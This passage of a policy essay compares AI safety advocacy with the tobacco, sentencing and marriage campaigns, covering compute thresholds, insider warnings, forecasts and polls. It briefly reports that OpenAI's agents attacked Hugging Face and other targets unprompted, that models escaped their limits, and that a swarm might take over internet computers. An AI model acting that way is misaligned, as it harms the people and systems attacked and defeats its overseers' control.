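Leicht doubts that better drafting would solve the problem. He argues that people join a movement because of a vague idea and some specific demands, and they judge its progress by the demands. If its leaders later ask for something else, followers may feel betrayed and the movement may split. Yet AI safety campaigners will have to change their demands repeatedly, because nobody knows for certain which policies would make advanced AI safe. The answer depends on facts that keep changing, such as how competitive Chinese models are and which stage of training adds most to a model's abilities. A popular movement usually can't adjust to such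 changes as quickly as a small group of experts can.

One of his examples is a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a model. Lawmakers find such a threshold convenient because a company can count operations before it knows what the finished model can do. But engineers keep learning to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a model trained just under the threshold would be as capable as one that would have needed about eight times the threshold when the law passed. To catch the same models, legislators would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁴. Companies can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing while it works on a question, which a training threshold does not count.

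The demand for a pause at the level of GPT-4 is more obviously out of date. If campaigners had built a movement around it, they would now be asking companies to withdraw products that people use every day, or explaining to their followers why they had raised the limit. Leicht wrote in 2025 that either demand would already be "basically unworkable".

Leicht contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. That demand was large and simple enough to unite people who disliked the EU for very different reasons. It did not transfer to other causes, and UKIP, the party most closely associated with it, did badly after the referendum. He thinks AI safety groups had no comparable demand because they had concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, that would not bring people out to protest.

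Nobody can count extinction risk the way they count road deaths, so leaders who wanted to change a demand would also have no figures to show their followers. Leicht therefore expects a movement to keep its old demands.

His argument about size has held up less well than the rest. He was writing before the October 2025 statement and a year before the Sanders-Casar bill, and a ban on superintelligence is surely ambitious enough for any movement. It can also be stated without naming a model or a number. But the difficulty he describes returns when somebody has to enforce the ban, as the change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" suggests.

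### Does a movement need to settle the details?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in the United States, thinks critics expect the wrong thing from a movement. She argued in 2023 that campaigners should tell politicians what the law ought to achieve and leave its wording to legislators and experts. By that standard, "pause AI" is an excellent demand. It is as simple to state as the marriage campaign's demand, and harder to misread than "regulate AI", which could mean almost anything. It also puts the burden of proof on companies, which would have to show that their systems are safe, rather than on the public.

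She is right that a slogan can outlast a threshold. But the demand for same-sex marriage was easy to carry out as well as to state. After *Obergefell*, county clerks could use the same licences, and judges the same divorce law, as they did for other couples. An official ordered to pause AI would need most of the machinery that Scher and colleagues describe. Elmore herself recognises that if algorithms improved while a pause held back computing power, the first large training run afterwards might produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. One remedy would be to let computing power rise on a fixed schedule, but campaigners would then have to defend that schedule as well as the slogan.

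Legislators often deal with changing technology by letting an agency update the rules. LawAI, a legal research group, accepts that compute thresholds may become obsolete but points out that governments use imperfect thresholds in every other field. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose limits the coalition could change after it took effect. A movement could then keep one demand, for an authority with the power to stop dangerous training, while officials revised the limits.

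The FDA's experience with tobacco suggests what campaigners would give up by leaving decisions to an agency. The 2009 law banned most flavoured cigarettes but left menthol to the FDA. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Health groups had wanted the FDA to have this authority for years, and after winning it they still had to fight over how the agency used it.

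Tobacco control is the best evidence that a movement can win with many demands. The campaign as a whole was unbounded, but most of its individual demands were bounded. A city council could ban smoking in restaurants, and diners would see the difference the same week. The measures also worked independently, since a smoke-free restaurant protected its own waiters even if the restaurant next door allowed smoking. And campaigners could judge their overall progress by a single figure, the share of adults who smoked.

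AI advocates can copy the first of these advantages. Incident reporting in New York is a bounded demand, and it is useful even if Texas has nothing similar. A pause is different, because one company's pause may achieve little if its competitors keep developing AI. Advocates also have no measure like the smoking rate, so they still face Leicht's problem of knowing when to change course.

Small laws can still lead to larger ones. The California bill that Newsom vetoed led to one he signed, much of which New York then copied. By September 2026 Newsom was ordering officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Even unsuccessful requests can be useful later. *Section by Section* (2026), the summary of Sanders's data centre bill, quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement among its reasons for acting.

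Civil unions became a step towards marriage partly because couples discovered what the unions lacked. Incident reports might likewise become a step towards further demands on AI companies. If companies kept reporting that models had escaped their limits even though the companies had followed their published frameworks, campaigners could argue that disclosure was not enough. The number of reports would be a poor measure of extinction risk, since it might rise only because companies had become more honest, but it would give supporters a reason they could understand for the next demand.

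Small laws can also relieve politicians of the need to do more. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish safety guidelines for AI agents. Companies could ignore the guidelines, according to Common Dreams. A legislator who supported only that bill could tell worried voters that he had acted. Wolfson avoided this problem in Vermont because he accepted civil unions and kept asking for marriage. AI advocates can do the same only if they agree on what to keep asking for, and Steinhauser and Sanders do not yet agree on a ban.

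## What happens when the industry's own people give the warning?

An insider warning is a public statement of danger by someone who works or has worked in the industry. Two of the people who endorsed Sanders's ban on superintelligence were working for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the time. A cigarette company's chemist who called for a ban on cigarettes in 1970 would probably have lost his job. Insider warnings hurt the cigarette companies, which had denied that smoking was dangerous. Sceptics doubt that they can hurt an AI company in the same way when its own leaders talk about the danger.

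### What the cigarette companies hid

On 4 January 1954 the main American manufacturers placed an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says their own research confirmed the harm, but they went on disputing it in public. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company's business was selling it. Another tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The chief executives who testified under oath about nicotine in April 1994 were continuing forty years of denial.

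Weeks later, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of Brown & Williamson's papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the company, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages. Williams had asked the company for money over his own heart disease, and a lawyer suing the industry later helped him buy a house. These facts made him a weaker witness, but that mattered little because the papers were genuine and anyone could compare them with the executives' sworn testimony.

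Jeffrey Wigand had a harder time because he was asking people to take his word. He had been Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993, and he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that its chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine. CBS held back the interview in November 1995 because its lawyers feared a lawsuit over his confidentiality agreement. It broadcast the interview the following February, after the Wall Street Journal published his testimony in Mississippi's case against the industry. Brown & Williamson sued him, and its investigators compiled a 500-page file attacking his character. By then he was a schoolteacher earning about a tenth of his old salary.

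### Companies and prosecutors who broke ranks

In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette manufacturers, broke with the rest of the industry by admitting that cigarettes cause cancer and are addictive. It also agreed to hand over documents, and in return 22 states settled their suits against it. Liggett had an obvious motive for the admission, but the states could still use it against the other companies.

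Philip Morris also had a motive for backing the 2009 law on FDA regulation of tobacco. It sold about half the country's cigarettes, and limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the leader. Its largest rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which critics called the Marlboro Monopoly Act. After Obama signed it, both rivals, but not Philip Morris, joined a suit against the advertising limits.

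Cigarettes were just as deadly even if the critics were right that Philip Morris, the market leader, backed regulation because it could profit from it.

Insiders also backed sentencing reform. In October 2015 more than 130 police chiefs, prosecutors and other officials formed Law Enforcement Leaders to Reduce Crime and Incarceration, which called for fewer and shorter mandatory minimums. Prosecutors who joined were giving up leverage they used every day, since the threat of a long mandatory sentence persuades defendants to plead guilty or testify against others. The association that represents federal assistant prosecutors opposed the change for that reason. The length of the sentences was already public, so the officials who joined contributed their professional judgement. They told legislators that police and prosecutors could do their jobs without long mandatory sentences.

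So far, AI insiders have been more like these police chiefs than like Wigand or Williams. Most of them offer an expert judgement about a danger their employers already acknowledge.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development. More than 1,100 had signed the request by the end of the month, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics immediately accused the signatories of seeking rules that would favour their employers, of showing off their virtue, and of asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

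Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September reached a much larger audience. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said their staff believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

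Brown & Williamson had tried to discredit Wigand. By contrast, two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried.

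Coxon did describe one kind of concealment, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, leaders of AI companies also hide some of what they believe, but they understate their worry rather than deny it. He offered no documents. Even if some leaked, a memo in which an executive called AI terrifying would embarrass him less than Yeaman's memo embarrassed Brown & Williamson, because the executive has probably said something similar in public.

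Within a week of the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over many of the internet's computers. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

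*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports how the other leaders responded. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing, though he said progress would still be rapid. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should make its own models safe and already had good reasons to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, wanted no new laws. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that he called the worries "made up".

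On 29 September these men met at the White House and agreed to sign a statement of AI safety principles that Zuckerberg had drafted. Huang and others then questioned Amodei about his public warnings, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Amodei answered that it was important to be honest.

Anti-tobacco campaigners could treat the industry as a single opponent until Liggett and Philip Morris broke away. People in the AI industry have publicly disagreed about the danger from the start, so advocates can quote Amodei to a senator who thinks the danger is science fiction, but the senator can quote Huang in reply.

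### Do the warnings sell the product?

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication who studies advertising, gives the commercial explanation in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. AI companies have spent enormous sums on a technology whose profits are uncertain, so they need investors and customers to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that way. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Serazio also points out that researchers and executives gave much the same warning in the open letter of March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment.

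Coxon had expected this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, but he does not accuse Coxon of lying, and he accepts that the danger may be real.

His own research raises a difficulty for the theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. When the companies advertise to customers, they evidently choose to offer help with everyday tasks, such as emails and book clubs, rather than warn of extinction. Investors may respond differently from customers. But Huang also profits from the AI boom, and he would have little reason to complain about Amodei's warnings if he thought they were good for business.

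Others doubt that the companies mean what they say. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*) that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

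### Would the rules favour the largest companies?

A warning can also serve a company by leading to rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. Executives' positions partly match their commercial interests. Martindale observes that the leading Western developers favour a slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are far less keen. Hassabis has proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry, to test new models. Musk suggested that companies review each other's models for a week or two before release, though a new company might reasonably worry about showing its best product to its largest competitors. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported careful pacing but warned that a handful of companies must not control it.

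The 2009 tobacco law suggests judging such proposals by which companies each rule would hold back. Its advertising limits protected Marlboro from its rivals. Compulsory testing and audits for AI would have a similar effect if they cost every company about the same, because a large company can pay more easily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This would instead slow the leading company most and give the others time to catch up.

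His proposals therefore include some rules that would suit a market leader and one that would hurt it. Legislators can choose among them without deciding whether he is sincere. They could exempt small companies from the audits, or make the largest ones pay for the evaluators. In 2009 the health groups faced a similar choice and accepted a law that Philip Morris liked, because they judged it better than no law.

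### How much should a warning change a listener's mind?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the speaker's motives. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so a listener who knows nothing else should give any one of them a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Insiders do not always speak up when they should, so suppose that they publicly warn about 30 of the 100 dangerous technologies.

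The listener also needs to know how likely insiders are to give the same warning about a safe technology. If that probability is 0.01, they raise 9 false alarms about the 900 safe technologies. Of the 39 warnings the listener hears, 30 are true, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to 77 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Probability of a warning if there is no danger | False alarms among 900 safe technologies | True warnings among 100 dangerous ones | Chance of danger after a warning |
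|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 30 | 77% |
| 0.03 | 27 | 30 | 53% |
| 0.15 | 135 | 30 | 18% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Serazio's objection amounts to putting AI in the bottom row, because a company with shares to sell might warn of catastrophe whether or not one was likely. Even there, the warning raises the listener's estimate a little. If insiders were just as likely to warn about safe technologies as dangerous ones, the warning would be worthless as evidence, but the estimate would stay at 10 percent rather than fall, because a commercial motive for warning does not show that the technology is safe.

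A warning moves towards the top row when the speaker gives something up to make it, because people seldom make sacrifices to say something they do not believe. Wigand lost a great deal by giving his warning. Coxon gave up his job about a month before Anthropic hoped to list its shares, but he also became famous, and other organisations were eager to have him. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, announced him as a speaker at the Pro-Human Assembly six days after his post. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs. Anthropic evidently tolerates their general statements about extinction, so they risked less by making them. Hubinger's remark that his own employer lacks a plan is harder to explain as advertising.

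A change of mind is also more informative than a familiar opinion. Musk says he has been warning about AI for a long time, so one more warning from him adds very little information. Amodei and Altman, however, both changed their positions as the evidence changed. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and that the events of the summer persuaded him to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Altman a leading supporter of acceleration, and reports that the attack on Hugging Face led him to pause training and to say that AI development might need pacing.

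The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, so Huang would probably call the fears exaggerated whether or not they were. His dismissal should not lower anyone's estimate of the risk by much.

A personal sacrifice by the person giving the warning is weaker evidence against an honest mistake than against a lie. Suppose sincere experts would wrongly sound the alarm about a safe technology with probability 0.05. Then, even if nobody lied or advertised, the listener would hear 45 false alarms and 30 true ones, and should put the chance of danger at 40 percent. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is frightened but weaker evidence that he is right, particularly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply to a company known for worrying about it.

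The number of signatures on a warning can also mislead. In the middle row of the table, a second, independent warning of the same quality would raise the estimate from 53 percent to about 92 percent. If the second person is only repeating the first, the estimate stays at 53 percent. The July letter had more than 1,300 signatures by September, but the signatories read the same papers and often work in the same buildings, so their judgments are not fully independent. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Nolan, is a more independent check. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. The researchers answered before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product, so the current share offerings cannot explain their fears, though they could still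 be wrong.

### What did Anthropic's delay cost?

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

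According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thought that estimate slightly too low. If the company kept to the 14-day wait while AI took over its research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers could go on using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

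Only the delay's cost to Anthropic, not its effect on safety, bears on whether Amodei means what he says. A six-week delay could lose the company customers while barely changing the date of a catastrophe. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, citing Reuters). They may have risen for other reasons, or because investors expected the delay to prevent an expensive accident. Either way, the rise makes it harder to present the delay as a great sacrifice.

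Many AI catastrophe advocates were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After the November essay, he thought that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause as soon as possible. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, had made a more practical complaint about the companies' earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

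Amodei still believes that stopping is neither possible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A listener who accepts his warning can therefore conclude that the right response is to let Anthropic continue a little more slowly. AI catastrophe advocates who want a ban can use his description of the danger, but they will have to explain why they reject his remedy.

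### Do people believe insiders?

Psychologists have found that a speaker gains credibility by arguing against his own interest. In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which could only harm him. The result helps explain why reformers valued prosecutors who wanted shorter sentences.

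It is less clear what interest readers think an AI researcher has. Those who think extinction talk helps sell AI will see Hubinger's warning as serving his employer, while those who think it frightens customers will see it as an admission that hurts his employer. Pollsters mostly ask about AI companies and executives, and the answers don't show which view people hold. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82 percent of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. They could have thought that executives exaggerated the danger or that they would ignore it.

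The size of Coxon's audience does not show that people believed him. A direct test would give three randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed in one group to a serving chief executive, in another to an employee who had resigned, and in the third to a university scientist with no ties to the industry. Half of each group could read Serazio's sales-pitch argument first. Campaigners would then know whether to put former employees in their advertisements and whether to answer that argument before anyone raises it.

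### Should worried employees leave?

On 8 October Transformer published an open letter to AI researchers from Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose work helped to create modern AI. He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. Bengio argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work could conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

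Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he runs that is trying to build safer AI, and he told readers that it needed people like them. By the standards Serazio applies to Amodei, this gives Bengio an interest too, although a non-profit has no shares that he could sell.

For a campaign, leaving and staying both have drawbacks. Leaving makes a warning more credible and frees the speaker to criticise a former employer by name. But Coxon's claims were hard to dismiss partly because Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and could confirm them. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Wigand's evidence was still useful more than two years after Brown & Williamson fired him because the company had been studying nicotine for decades, but a researcher who leaves an AI company may know little about the models it is training a year later.

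Joe Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Amodei named METR as an example of a group that could supply evaluators to work inside the companies. These evaluators would see current models without depending on the developer for their careers, provided that someone else paid their salaries and the developer could not end the arrangement when it disliked their findings.

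### What California learned from tobacco

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on regulating AI. Their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025, three months before he signed the milder SB 53. It uses tobacco as one of its historical cases, but says the comparison does not imply that AI companies have the same motives or will follow the same course.

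Cigarette makers knew more about their product than anyone else, and no law made them share that information. They lobbied for the mild warning label that Congress adopted and fought stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Only lawsuits brought the evidence out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend requiring AI developers to disclose their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, and giving legal protection to outsiders who test models. They expect careful developers to benefit too, because a company that has published its safety practices and let others check them should be easier to defend in court.

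This lesson applies even if the companies admit that AI is dangerous. An executive can say that AI might kill everyone and still keep quiet about a failed test, a stolen model or an objection from his own safety team. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026), who thinks AI companies mislead the public much as cigarette makers did, points to another tobacco method that companies can use while loudly warning about AI. Technology companies pay for academic research, and readers often do not hear about the conflict of interest.

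Bommasani and colleagues add that disclosure alone is not enough, since the cigarette companies confused the public even when good evidence was available. Someone independent has to check what a company reports. For example, Anthropic uses its new models internally, so only people with access to its internal systems could tell whether its 14-day wait had lasted 14 days or four.

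## Do time, cost and rival countries change the comparison?

The sceptics' usual list of four differences leaves out time, the burden a reform puts on other people, and whether a country can adopt it alone. A two-week wait would have meant little to the marriage campaigners, who needed 22 years to get from the Hawaii ruling to *Obergefell*, but it might matter in AI, where some forecasters expect machines to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027.

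### How long the older campaigns took

| | Starting point | National victory | Years | A defeat on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco control | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | FDA authority, 2009 | 45 | Senate bill fails, 1998 |
| Sentencing reform | Mandatory minimums, 1986 | First Step Act, 2018 | 32 | Congress overrules the Sentencing Commission, 1995 |
| Marriage equality | Hawaii ruling, 1993 | *Obergefell*, 2015 | 22 | Defense of Marriage Act, 1996 |
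| AI catastrophe advocacy | Open letter asking for a pause, 2023 | None yet | Almost 4 so far | Veto of California's SB 1047, 2024 |

The starting points are debatable. Counting from Wolfson's law school thesis would add ten years to the marriage campaign, and Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous AI long before 2023. The campaigns also made useful gains before their national victories. Same-sex couples could marry in Massachusetts 11 years after the Hawaii ruling, and Congress first cut the crack ratio 24 years after creating it. AI advocates have been fairly quick to win a first law, though a mild one: California's SB 53 came two and a half years after the open letter.

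Changing minds took much of the time. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about two percentage points a year from 2004. At that rate, AI advocates would need five years to raise support for a policy from 40 percent to 50. If they started at the end of 2026, they would gain about two points by the end of 2027 and reach 50 percent at the end of 2031.

### How much time do AI advocates have?

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) suggests that advocates do not have five years. All its authors think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

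These forecasts have moved a great deal. The group also tracks an earlier milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. The group's dates moved slightly earlier in August, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November they moved much earlier. An estimate that can move by more than a year in one quarter is imprecise and could move back, though every revision in 2026 made the dates earlier.

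If the November forecast is right, advocates may have only one Congress to persuade. The Congress elected in November 2026 sits from January 2027 to January 2029. Lawsuits may also be too slow. Florida passed its law on tobacco suits in 1994 and settled with the companies in 1997. At that pace, the case Florida brought against OpenAI in June 2026 would end in 2029.

The older campaigns had time to try again after losing. Tobacco campaigners failed to pass one large bill in 1998 and then won many of its parts separately. The marriage campaign changed its advertisements after voters in state after state had banned same-sex marriage. AI advocates have already recovered from one defeat. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the legislature passed a replacement, which he signed about a year after the veto.

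Defeats in the earlier campaigns did harm. Cigarettes kept killing people throughout the 45 years, and some couples died before they could marry. But campaigners could try again after a loss, and a state that had banned same-sex marriage could later allow it. Nobody could try again after human extinction, so advocates can learn from a lost vote on AI only if the loss does not lead to the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

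Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), give a reason to expect more time. They think that AI will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. If most of AI's effects depend on changes like the hospital's, reformers may have many years to fail and recover.

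Slow institutions protect well against people gradually handing their decisions to machines, because each institution has to agree to do it. They protect less well against a system that escapes control or a person who wants help with a biological weapon, because neither needs an institution's approval. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without any institution having to adopt them. Kapoor and his colleagues want society to become more resilient, which would limit the damage in such cases, but building defences also takes time.

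An advocate who is unsure which forecast to believe can still rule out some plans. A twenty-year effort to change attitudes is nearly useless if the AI Futures Project is right, while a state bill that could pass next year is worth having under either forecast. But advocates who win quickly by exaggerating may regret it if AI takes another twenty years. The deadline also depends partly on the campaign, because the November forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, and winning a slowdown would give advocates more time to pursue their other goals.

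### Most people agree, but do they care enough?

Marriage campaigners spent years persuading people who disagreed with them, whereas AI advocates start with most of the public already on their side about the speed of development. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, AP reports.

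Voters also think their government is doing too little. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, 57 percent of registered voters thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent thought the same of Congress. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, a larger share than for foreign competition or illegal immigration. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, adds that 62 percent feared AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were worried about a possible threat to human survival, and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies.

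People can call a danger serious in a survey without giving anything up. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten voters also told AP-NORC that cutting the cost of living should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities. This doesn't show that voters care equally about prices and AI, because respondents in the AI survey rated how important each aim of AI policy was, while AP-NORC asked what Congress should work on.

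Pollsters learn more about an issue's salience when they make people choose among issues. In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 Americans to pick the country's most important problem from a list that did not include AI. The economy came first with 22 percent, then threats to democracy with 13 and corruption with 11. Only 7 percent chose "other", so AI would have trailed those three problems even if everyone who chose "other" had meant AI. The poll may understate concern about AI, since a person who expects AI to take her job could have chosen the category for the economy and jobs.

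The election brought no sign of a large change. On polling day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). A few days earlier, Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Yam News reports that Kokotajlo thinks AI is important but is not, and should not be, most Americans' main issue.

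Priorities can change much faster than opinions, which is good news for AI advocates. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose by 14 points in the ten months to October 2026. Support for same-sex marriage took about seven years to rise by the same amount.

But campaigners can take little of the credit, because those ten months included the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and a public quarrel among the heads of the largest AI companies. Attention that rises with the news can also fall when the news changes. An AI campaign therefore needs a bill ready for the next alarming event, whereas the marriage campaign could plan years ahead around a slow and fairly steady trend.

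Low salience hurts a campaign more when its opponents feel strongly. Gun control groups had many sympathisers but still struggled against the NRA's large and loyal membership. The AI industry has no comparable membership, but it has donors, and a legislator who expects few people to vote on AI has little reason to defy them.

### Who would pay?

Same-sex marriage took almost nothing away from other people. Governments gave up a little revenue, such as Windsor's estate tax, but heterosexual couples' marriages did not change. Shorter drug sentences took some leverage from prosecutors, but they also saved money on prisons, which helped attract conservatives.

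Tobacco control was much more expensive for those it affected. The 1998 settlement alone required payments that averaged a little over $8 billion a year. Smokers paid higher taxes, and farmers in North Carolina feared for their income. Even so, most of the cost fell on one industry and its customers. Three in five Americans did not smoke in 1964, and the share was larger by the time of the settlement. The states also had a financial reason to join the campaign, because a victory would repay what they had spent on sick smokers, whereas they can expect no such payment from an AI pause.

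A pause would hurt more kinds of people. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the 2023 letter, mostly because they expect it to keep improving. Chip makers would sell less, and data centre builders could lose contracts. The effect on users depends on the rule. A ban on training larger models would leave today's products running, as the 2023 letter proposed, but people would have to wait for better ones, including any that could speed up medical research.

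Many Americans seem willing to wait. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 48 percent agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while only 31 percent wanted development to continue for its benefits (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, more than half of Americans thought slowing AI would be good (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026).

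Opponents of a pause would probably argue that it threatens economic growth, which could persuade voters who care most about prices and pay. Advocates can answer that a pause protects jobs, which 84 percent of voters think AI endangers. Both claims are predictions, and whether the public sees a pause as a sacrifice will largely depend on which one it believes.

Defence is a harder problem for AI catastrophe advocates. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, as reported by Yam News, 57 percent of voters opposed letting the government use AI to decide what its forces should strike, up from 49 percent in August 2025. But a person can object to that use and still want American forces to have the best AI for intelligence or cyber defence. Cigarettes and marriage licences had no military value, so the older campaigns never had to answer objections from the military.

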